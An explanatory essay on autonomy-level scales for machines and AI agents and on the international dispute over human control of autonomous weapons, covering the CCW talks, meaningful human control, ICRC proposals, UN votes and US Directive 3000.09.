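# How much autonomy AI systems should have and how much human oversight is enough: why states disagree

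## What autonomy levels and human oversight are

A machine's autonomy is the extent to which it carries out a task without a person's involvement. Human oversight is what people do to direct, check, stop or correct a machine, at any stage. Governments disagree about which decisions a weapon, a car or a bank's computer may make alone, and about what a person has to do before, during and after the machine acts. Some of that disagreement is about facts or values, but a fair amount comes from vocabulary, because diplomats and legislators adopted terms that engineers had coined for other purposes.

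When an air-defence gun on a warship is in automatic mode, its radar finds an incoming missile, its computer classes the missile as a threat, and the gun fires, all within seconds. The crew does most of its work earlier, when an officer judges that the situation calls for automatic mode, sets the sector the gun will cover and switches it on. During the engagement, a sailor can watch a screen and press a stop control if there is time. A bank's software can similarly score loan applications and refuse everyone below a cut-off without staff having to do anything at the time. Staff chose the data and the cut-off months before, and an employee may review the case if the applicant complains. Lawyers call such a refusal a solely automated decision, meaning a decision about a person in which no human has a meaningful part.

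Both machines act without anyone approving each act, but the people around them face very different demands. The sailor has seconds and cannot take back a shot, while the bank employee has weeks and can reverse a refusal, though only for applicants who object. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated industries, distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the system's design, from whether the action can be undone, which depends on the action itself.

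Three phrases recur in the debate. A human is *in the loop* when the machine cannot complete an action until that person approves it, *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself but the person can watch and stop it, and *out of the loop* when the person neither approves the action nor supervises the machine. The gun in automatic mode has a human on the loop. If the crew switches it to wait for a firing order, the same sailor is in the loop. With the loan software, humans are out of the loop, at least until someone complains.

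### The main scales

Engineers wanted finer distinctions than the three loop phrases provide. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remote-controlled underwater vehicles. No robot could then do such work alone, so the interesting cases lay between full manual control and full automation. According to Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was meant to counter the popular view at the time that a system was either automated or not. The table paraphrases the short version that most later writers use and adds the loop phrases.

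| Level | What the computer does | Where the human stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Decides and acts |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Decides and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
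| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the human | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | Out of the loop |

The columns correspond only loosely. Level 6 covers veto windows of both two seconds and two days, which for most purposes are different arrangements. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, point out that the original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", whereas later researchers applied it to whole missions. They quote Sheridan's own remark that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

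Two decades later, Sheridan helped improve the scale. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The loan software gathers records, computes a score, picks a refusal and sends the letter, so all four stages are highly automated. If a bank has an employee read the score and make the decision, the third stage becomes less automated while the first two stay the same. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose the degree of automation for each stage mainly by its effect on human performance, and then by the system's reliability and the consequences of its decisions. Their reason was that automation changes the work people do and can give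 them new coordination tasks.

The usual reference for road vehicles is J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International. It defines six levels: no automation (0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). The levels are based on the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to it, but not choosing the destination. At level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at level 2 it handles both while the driver keeps watch. From level 3 upward the system performs the whole driving task, and these levels differ mostly in who takes over when something goes wrong.

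SAE's earlier edition (2016) gives examples of that difference. When a level 3 feature driving in a motorway traffic jam reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, it signals the human to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. The human then steers around the wreck. A level 4 shuttle that develops a fault in a city centre turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help without human involvement. Level 4 systems work only within set conditions, such as a mapped district, while level 5 systems work on every road that a human driver could manage.

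Two of SAE's conventions matter well beyond cars. First, the level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at level 1 in the morning and level 3 in the afternoon. Second, the level describes the role the designers gave the human, even if the human doesn't perform it. SAE still considers someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control to be the driver. A regulator can therefore learn from a level 1 rating who should be watching the road, but not whether that person is doing so.

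The newest of the four scales covers AI agents, programs that use an AI model to take actions such as browsing the web or running code. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate all five levels with the same model, the same tools and the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

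- **Operator (level 1).** The user plans and does the work, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a document on request.
- **Collaborator (level 2).** Both work from a shared plan, and the user can take over any piece of it.
- **Consultant (level 3).** The agent leads and asks for the user's views. The user can comment or pause the work but may have no means of taking it over.
- **Approver (level 4).** The agent comes back only when it needs a password, say, or a signature on a consequential step.
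- **Observer (level 5).** The agent writes the whole report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Since the model and tools stay the same, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a choice developers make, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can stop for permission at every step, while a very limited one that only does arithmetic in the background can run all day unsupervised. One problem with using the scale in law is that their definition allows the "user" to be another AI program, so an agent at the approver level may not have a human approver.

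### Why one number misleads

A military drone can take off, follow a route and fly home after losing its radio link, all without a pilot, while a human picks every target. Its navigation sits near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale and its targeting near the bottom. Averaging the two would be meaningless, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would deal almost entirely with the targeting.

The order of the levels is also doubtful. At level 3 the computer only narrows the options, but Johnson and colleagues ask who holds the power if the person receiving the short list has no other way to know what the options were. An officer may formally choose among five targets that software drew from several thousand candidates. Whether the officer is actually in charge depends on what else the officer can see, which the level number doesn't measure.

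Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on how its task is defined. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the driverless cars that entered the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency. Those cars were fully autonomous at getting around the course but could not have gone to buy groceries. If an engineer defines the task narrowly enough, nearly any machine is fully autonomous. Johnson and colleagues infer that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation, and that it makes little sense as a property of the machine alone. In diplomacy, a government that wants to call its weapon non-autonomous can define the task broadly enough to include something a human does, while a critic can define it narrowly enough to leave humans out.

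The numbers and names of levels do not carry over between scales. For example, "consultant" describes nearly opposite arrangements in two of them. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the user, whom the agent asks for advice while it works. In another scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces in a survey of such schemes, the consultant is the AI, which does nothing until a human calls on it.

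Most of these scales also describe what happens around the moment of action, but people can exert control well before it. Engineers do so during design, when they decide which objects a gun's software will treat as threats or which data a loan model may use. A commander does so at activation by choosing the place, hours and mode, and an operator does so during operation by approving or stopping particular acts. In 2019, states negotiating over autonomous weapons similarly concluded that people can exercise responsibility "in various ways" across a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a record of those talks. They did not settle whether control at one stage can make up for its absence at another. For example, an officer who limits a weapon to tanks in one valley for one hour has constrained it a great deal, but still cannot respond if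 a family shelters beside one of the tanks.

### The 2012 advice to drop levels

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which gives the US Secretary of Defense independent advice, discussed several of these problems in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) and recommended abandoning autonomy levels. It had reviewed many military-funded studies of the levels and found them of little help to designers, and in some ways harmful.

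The task force mainly objected that levels focus attention on the computer, when what matters is how the computer and its operator work together. It also thought levels misrepresented missions. A mission consists of many functions, often running at once, and each can divide the work between human and machine differently, so a system can be at more than one level at the same time. Some military offices had nonetheless turned Sheridan's descriptive levels into development roadmaps, as if each level were a harder engineering milestone than the last. The task force blamed this for brittle designs, which needed extra staff to cover the gaps and coped badly with surprises.

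Instead of using levels, it proposed that designers ask three questions about each system. They would ask whose work each function supports, from the vehicle operator up to the mission commander, how the division of labour changes between launch, mission and return, and what the system gives up for each gain. For example, designers may have to trade off peak performance on expected missions against the ability to adapt to unexpected ones.

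The task force thought the Pentagon was using too little autonomy, and one of its complaints about autonomy levels was that they fed commanders' fears of machines acting without limits. It also insisted that humans supervise all autonomous systems to some degree. That is probably true, but it is a weak claim because both a sailor with a finger on the stop control and someone who reads the log the next morning count as supervising. The framework helps a designer allocate work but doesn't establish how much supervision is enough.

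Levels remain in use despite the advice against them. SAE has since revised its scale, and new scales for AI agents keep appearing. One reason must be that officials need short labels. SAE says one purpose of its levels is to help settle the scope of laws and regulations, and the Defense Science Board's three views would be clumsy for that.

### Describing a level and permitting it

Placing a system at a level on an autonomy scale describes the system but does not authorize it to operate at that level. SAE calls its taxonomy "descriptive and informative rather than normative" and imposes no requirements through it. Feng and colleagues also present their five sketches as descriptions.

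Feng and colleagues then propose a tool for the second step, the autonomy certificate. An outside body, perhaps a government agency or a non-profit, would test an agent and set the highest level at which it may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that could alter databases, for example, the certificate would need renewing. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. National rules for driverless cars also move from describing autonomy to permitting it.

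The added rule does not follow from the levels, though it may well be sensible. Feng and colleagues note that a level 5 agent may be acceptable if it is confined to a sealed simulation. They also judge that an agent that can earn money by itself poses similar risks to one that needs a single click of approval first. A regulator who looked only at the level would overestimate the risk of the sealed agent and overstate the difference in risk between the other two.

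In arms talks, describing a weapon is hard to separate from deciding whether to prohibit it, because everyone drafting a description knows that a prohibition may later apply to it. The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) that emerged from the 2026 Geneva talks is a weapon able to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. Each of those verbs can determine whether an existing weapon falls into the category. In July of that year, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

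### Technical and political questions

A technical question here means one that agreed facts and methods would settle, such as how often a naval gun's software mistakes an airliner for a missile, or how many refused loan applicants would have repaid their loans. These questions are still technical even if they are very hard to answer or the evidence is secret, as a navy's test results may be.

A political question is one that remains after everyone agrees on the facts, because it concerns values, who should bear risk, or who should have authority. Even if all sides accept that automatic mode saves more sailors than manual mode and slightly raises the danger to civilian aircraft, they can still disagree about whether the navy may shift risk from its crews to passengers who never consented to it. Similarly, a bank and its critics could agree on the loan model's error rate but disagree about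 whether a person has a right to a human decision, and whether the bank, a regulator or a court should determine that.

Many disputes involve both facts and value judgments. Researchers can measure how many errors operators catch when they have ten seconds to veto an action, but whether that is enough is a value judgment. The test that Feng and colleagues propose for assigning autonomy levels also involves both. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent's success rate reaches a threshold, T. The involvement needed at that point determines the level. An agent might count as fully autonomous with T at 80 per cent but need constant approval with T at 99 per cent. Experiments can show how much involvement the agent needs at any value of T, but someone still has to choose T, and a sensible choice depends on who gets hurt when the agent fails.

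Whether to call the gun "autonomous" is a question about how to use the word. Two engineers could settle it by agreeing on a definition, without discovering anything new or resolving a conflict of values. The question becomes political once a law attaches consequences to the label.

### The law of war and the treaty forum

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, binds anyone who uses a weapon in war, including an autonomous one. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires commanders to check their targets and take feasible steps to spare civilians. Digital Watch records that states agreed in 2017 that this law applies fully to autonomous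 weapons. They have disagreed since then about whether it needs additions.

States discuss the matter mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and in 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, to draft text on autonomous weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so any one party can block a text or keep out wording it dislikes. In 2021 the group held three sessions and could not agree even on how to describe its own discussions. The main military powers belong to the treaty, so any text that passes has their consent.

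## The case for a treaty that requires human control of weapons

Most governments say they want a new treaty on autonomous weapons. By August 2026, 130 had said so, according to *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a briefing from Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. Supporters commonly argue that the law of war developed on the assumption that people choose targets, and that it has gaps when machines choose them. Broadly, they want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and require human control over the rest.

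Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty at the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some of them had sought one for years. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed opening negotiations in 2018. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, announced in 2021 that the government would seek a ban, and called it abhorrent to delegate the decision to take a human life to machines. In 2023 Mexico joined other Latin American and Caribbean states in the Belén Communiqué, which called for a treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, told a conference in Vienna in 2024 that this was an "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the building of the atomic bomb. He meant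 that governments had only a short time left to set limits.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has called machines with the power to take lives morally repugnant. In October 2023, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian guardian of the law of war, jointly called for new rules. Guterres wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (Stop Killer Robots, 2023). He was still urging "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a video message to the Review Conference (Deen, 2026). The conference gave the expert group two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether the text will be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

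### What "meaningful human control" means

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and the group wanted to know what that control would consist of. That year, the group proposed three requirements: the people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's effects; a person must take a positive action to start the attack; and those people must be accountable for the outcome.

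In a 2016 paper, the group Article 36 started from two premises: that a machine using force with no human control is unacceptable, and that someone who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them is not really in control. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, since hardly anyone defends the weapon described in the first. Article 36 accepted that "appropriate" or "effective" might serve as well as "meaningful" to describe the control required. It wanted an adjective to make governments explain how much control they had in mind, and of what kind.

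The vagueness helped the phrase spread, because diplomats could endorse it without agreeing on what it required. Two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, tried to make it more precise in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility in which people control their behaviour when it comes from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They applied the theory to a weapon together with the people and organisations around it, and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

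- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. If a good reason not to attack appears, the attack should not happen.
- **Tracing.** It must be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who understands what it can do and understands that others may rightly blame them for its effects.

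Suppose the officer sends a weapon to destroy tanks in one valley for one hour, and a family is sheltering beside one of the tanks. The family's presence is a reason not to fire. If the weapon recognises only tanks and nobody is watching, it fires anyway, and the arrangement fails the tracking condition. At least two changes could fix this. Engineers can give the weapon a reliable means of detecting people near a tank and holding fire. Or the officer can check with a drone that no people are in the valley, and cut the hour to ten minutes so that nobody has time to walk in. In the second case the weapon still cannot detect people, but the officer has taken the reason not to fire into account in advance.

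Suppose the weapon sometimes mistakes a tractor for a tank at dusk. The engineers know about this fault but not where the army will use the weapon. The officer knows there are farms in the valley but has never heard of the fault. No one knows both facts, so no one meets the tracing condition, even if everyone followed the rules. If the engineers tell the officer about the fault and the officer launches at dusk anyway, the officer understood the danger and can fairly take the blame.

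Requiring a person to approve each shot would not by itself fix either problem. An operator who sees a box labelled "tank" and has five seconds to approve the shot can't see the family and doesn't know about the tractors, and even a well-informed operator may defer to the machine. The ten-minute attack on the empty valley could satisfy both conditions without anyone approving individual shots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is therefore more demanding than an approval rule in some cases and more permissive in others.

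The word "relevant" makes the account difficult to turn into a treaty. Testers can measure how reliably a weapon holds fire when people are nearby, but they can't determine which reasons it ought to respond to or how often it may miss one. Governments would have to agree on both before the two conditions could work as law.

### The legal argument

The rules on attacks apply to people. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Treaty supporters particularly emphasize proportionality, because there is no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage. The advantage of destroying a bridge depends on what the enemy is doing that day and what the commander hopes to achieve, and it may disappear if the enemy retreats. On this view, a commander who leaves the weighing to a machine has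 not done what the law requires, even if the result is acceptable.

The best objection is that the commander can do the weighing beforehand. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, specialists in military law, argued along these lines in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). Armed forces already have formal methods for estimating civilian harm. The commander would still make the value judgement by deciding how much harm would be acceptable for each kind of target, and the machine would only have to estimate whether an attack stayed below that limit.

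Treaty supporters reply that such a judgement becomes outdated. The 1977 protocol also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, but after the weapon is launched, this may not be apparent to anyone. The argument seems right for a weapon that searches a whole province for a week, since the commander could hardly have foreseen all the attacks it might make. It is much less persuasive for a weapon that searches an empty valley for ten minutes. The legal argument therefore makes a good case for limiting where and for how long a weapon can operate, but a weaker case against letting a machine select targets at all.

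### The moral argument

Some supporters of a treaty would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons always complied with the law. Egypt's delegate told the UN in 2023 that an algorithm might determine what is legal but "can never determine what is ethical", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2013 report and later essays. He thought that any decision to kill someone should be made by a human who can grasp what a death means and might show mercy. An autonomous weapon works from a target profile, the set of sensor readings that will cause it to attack, such as a shape, a heat signature or a way of moving. If the profile describes people, the weapon kills a person for matching it, without anyone having considered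 whether that person should die. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation".

Critics answer that there is nothing dignified about being killed by an artillery shell, or by a frightened or vengeful soldier. Gunners often know nothing about the people they kill. And if a machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, banning it for the sake of dignity would lead to more civilian deaths, which seems inconsistent with respect for people.

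Defenders of the argument reply that dignity concerns how the decision to kill is made, not how the victim dies. A gunner who shells a trench has at least decided to kill the people in it, and could have refused. I think this is a real difference between shelling and an attack by an autonomous weapon.

It does not show that the difference outweighs the lives a more accurate machine might save. No experiment could show that, because the two sides may agree on every casualty figure and still disagree. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who is critical of autonomous weapons, warned in 2019 against basing the case on dignity alone.

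### The accountability argument

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot did this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow argued that no one could fairly be blamed when the machine does it. The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and if it learns from experience, they can't predict everything it will do. The commanding officer ordered the mission but not this attack, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less the officer's orders determine what it does. Punishing the machine makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow held that in a just war, someone can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Later writers call this problem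 the responsibility gap.

In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a sufficiently senior person could close the gap by accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. An officer who risked prison for a robot's acts would presumably be careful about where to send it. States can also owe compensation for unlawful harm even if nobody proves that a particular soldier was guilty.

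Sparrow's defenders can reply that these schemes identify someone to punish or to pay compensation, but not someone at fault. An officer who read the test reports, followed the rules and was unlucky doesn't deserve a war criminal's sentence, whatever the officer signed. But there may also be nobody to blame when a well-maintained ordinary missile breaks a fin and kills people in a house, and few people conclude from this that all missiles are immoral. The lack of a responsible person is most troubling when a weapon works as designed but behaves in ways its users could not have foreseen. This is a strong reason to prohibit unpredictable weapons, and the tracing condition is one attempt to ensure, before launch, that somebody will be answerable.

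### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC set out its recommendations in 2021, and they remain the most specific in the treaty camp:

- **Ban unpredictable systems.** This covers autonomous weapons whose design or manner of use prevents people from sufficiently understanding, predicting and explaining their effects.
- **Ban systems that target people.** This covers autonomous weapons designed or used to apply force against persons.
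- **Limit the rest.** States would restrict the types of target, for instance to objects that are military by nature, and the duration, geographical area and scale of use. They would also restrict the situations of use, for instance to places without civilians, and require human supervision with the ability to step in and switch the weapon off in time.

The ICRC did not set numbers for the limits on duration, area and scale. The limits are meant to let a person judge a specific attack, so a limit that suits an empty stretch of sea would be far too loose for a town.

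The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turns parts of this list into treaty language. It endorses a draft ban on using weapons when users cannot anticipate and limit their effects in an attack as the law requires. It also contains two clauses missing from that summer's draft. One would prohibit developing or using weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that banned such mines, which are in effect very simple autonomous weapons.

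The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Those at risk include civilians and soldiers who are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, all of whom the law protects. A soldier's status can change in a moment, and the signs may be hard to see. The ICRC also warns that such weapons could reach police forces, armed groups and criminals. Police may generally use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a weapon that fires when someone matches a profile could hardly ensure that.

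These are mostly claims about risk, and better engineering could weaken some of them. If a machine learned to recognise surrender more reliably than soldiers do, the ICRC's argument about surrender would be weaker, but Heyns's argument would not. Stop Killer Robots worries that the Geneva talks focus so much on compliance with existing law that delegates are losing sight of the broader reasons for human control.

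The ban also covers less than the dignity argument seems to require. It would still allow an autonomous weapon to destroy a tank with a crew inside, because the target profile describes a vehicle. Nobody would have considered those soldiers individually either. The line is clear enough in practice, but someone who objects to all killing without a human decision would have to support a broader ban.

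The second clause would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Under the law, an ordinary object can also become a lawful target through its location, use or intended purpose, but it regains protection when the circumstances change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. An attacker may lawfully strike the bus while the soldiers are aboard. If they get off before a weapon programmed to find the bus arrives, the bus still matches the target description, and the weapon kills the civilian passengers. A tank also looks the same to the sensors an hour later, but it is usually still a lawful target.

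The restriction would make it harder for an army to fight insurgents, because most of the targets are pickup trucks, houses and other civilian objects that fighters have taken over, and a person would have to select each one. The restriction also does not protect civilians who are near a military target such as a tank, so the ICRC wants it combined with the limits on time, area and scale.

### The General Assembly votes

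Supporters often point to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
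|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The final 2023 tally comes from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), and Arab News's *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) lists the four opponents. Niger had also voted against the resolution in the First Committee. For 2024, Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) gives the First Committee vote count, and the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* gives the General Assembly's. The 2025 figures come from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*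 (2025) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Small changes in these totals mean little. Support for the 2023 resolution fell by twelve votes between the First Committee and the General Assembly, but ten fewer states cast any vote in the Assembly, so lower attendance probably explains most of the drop. The rise from 156 in the First Committee in 2025 to 163 a year later is only seven votes, which is smaller than the 2023 drop.

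Some states have withdrawn their support for the resolution. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and against in 2025. Poland voted in favour at the committee stage in 2023, then abstained in the Assembly in 2024 and 2025. *United Nations*, a note on the vote from the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine among the other states that abstained in 2024. Ukraine was at war with Russia and the others lie on or near Russia's borders, so they may have expected to need autonomous weapons.

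A vote in favour does not commit a state to a treaty. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and the Assembly has asked for little in them. In 2023 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, in 2024 it arranged informal talks in New York, and in 2025 it called on the CCW's parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". None of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations.

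Delegates' explanations in 2023 show that states cast the same vote for different reasons. The United States voted yes but rejected any parallel process that might weaken the Geneva group. Japan and Australia also voted yes and likewise wanted the work to stay in Geneva, whereas Pakistan voted yes because it wanted a new binding protocol. Türkiye abstained because the final text did not address some of its concerns. Its delegate said that weapons without meaningful human control conflict with the law of war, but that existing law should be enough to deal with them. Russia opposed both a binding instrument and a moratorium. Argentina told the committee in 2023 that it had helped to submit a draft binding protocol, but it abstained two years later.

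Counts of treaty supporters are a better measure of states' willingness to be bound, and they are lower. Although 130 countries favour a treaty in principle, Stop Killer Robots counted just over 70 in August 2026 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Geneva text. JURIST reported that during the Review Conference in November, the group counted 98 that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, though being open to negotiations does not commit a state to ratifying the result.

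A formal proposal for a new protocol would be a more revealing test. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can submit one in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree, which means at least 65, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The states ready to negotiate on the Geneva text in August included 66 CCW parties, one more than required. Each would have to agree in writing, knowing that the United States and Russia oppose the project, but could still refuse the resulting treaty.

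## The case for leaving the degree of control to each state

A sailor watching a ship's gun over open sea and an officer sending an armed drone into a city need different amounts of control over their weapons. The United States, Russia, India, Israel and Türkiye cite such differences to argue that existing law is enough, and that each state should work out for itself how much control its forces need to comply with it.

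Treaty supporters partly accept that the right degree of control depends on the situation, which is why the ICRC put no numbers on its proposed limits. A single rule strict enough for a city could leave a ship unable to stop a salvo of missiles. Supporters reply that a treaty can let the limits vary with the situation. Someone must then judge whether a state has set its limits well, and the five governments want each state to judge that for itself.

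### Where the five governments differ

At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

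India told the same meeting that states "inhabit different security realities". It has nuclear-armed rivals on two borders, and a treaty that those rivals ignored would presumably leave it worse off than no treaty. India also opposed stigmatising new technologies. The software that lets a weapon recognise a truck also has civilian uses, and India did not want rules to impede legitimate research or peaceful applications. But it wanted the group to discuss how states carry out the agreed principles at home.

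Of the five, the United States has proposed the most developed plan for common guidance. In September it asked for more work on how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, and for voluntary exchanges about military practice. On 4 November it proposed that the group spend five more years developing a non-binding instrument, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021) describes a similar earlier offer.

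Russia and the United States also differ over the word "control". In March 2026 the US delegation rejected "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary published at the US military academy. The delegation was concerned that focusing on technical control over a machine might obscure the responsibility of the commander who uses it. Russia accepts the word but doesn't want other states to specify what control involves.

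Israel has stressed the military and humanitarian advantages of the technology. Türkiye is closer to the states that want a treaty because it accepts the standard of meaningful human control, though it does not accept that new law is needed. Both governments objected to parts of the 2026 text.

These positions can change. An older list in the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* includes New Zealand among the opponents of a pre-emptive ban, along with Israel, Russia, Türkiye and the United States. New Zealand has since helped lead the push for a treaty.

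### How US Directive 3000.09 works

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) shows in detail what national control can involve. The department issued it in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon.

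Suppose the army wants a drone that circles over an area, looks for tanks and dives on them. The first step is to classify it as autonomous or semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Federation of American Scientists quoted that definition from the 2012 directive, and the 2023 version keeps its substance. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), this includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in by themselves on a target that a person chose. The drone acts as a semi-autonomous weapon if the operator picks one tank on a screen for it to chase, and as an autonomous one if the operator sends it to attack any tank it finds in a valley.

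Designers must then make sure that the people who command and operate the drone can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force. The operator's screen has to show the drone's status and which actions the drone will perform and which are left to the operator. Operators must also have clear procedures for switching the drone's functions on and off. Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon has never clearly defined "appropriate". The Lieber Institute's commentary suggests that a gun defending against drones may need less human input during an attack than a circling munition over a city.

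The drone must then undergo realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, for instance by putting out decoy tanks. The tests should give "sufficient confidence" that the drone will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the drone can't do so, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The directive's general policy sets no acceptable error rate, and it has a senior research official oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

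An autonomous drone of this kind also needs senior review, in which three top officials must approve it before formal development and again before the army fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The Pentagon's research chief joins them for the first decision and its acquisition chief for the second. If the army later changes the drone's algorithms, targets or operating environment beyond what the officials approved, the drone needs both approvals again.

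Many weapons are exempt from senior review, and some are outside the directive altogether.

| Weapon and use | Classification | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that follows a tank an operator selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Ship's gun firing at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Autonomous, with an operator supervising local defence | No |
| Device that selects enemy equipment and jams it without physical force | Autonomous, non-lethal and non-kinetic | No |
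| Drone that finds and attacks any tank in a valley | Autonomous | Twice |
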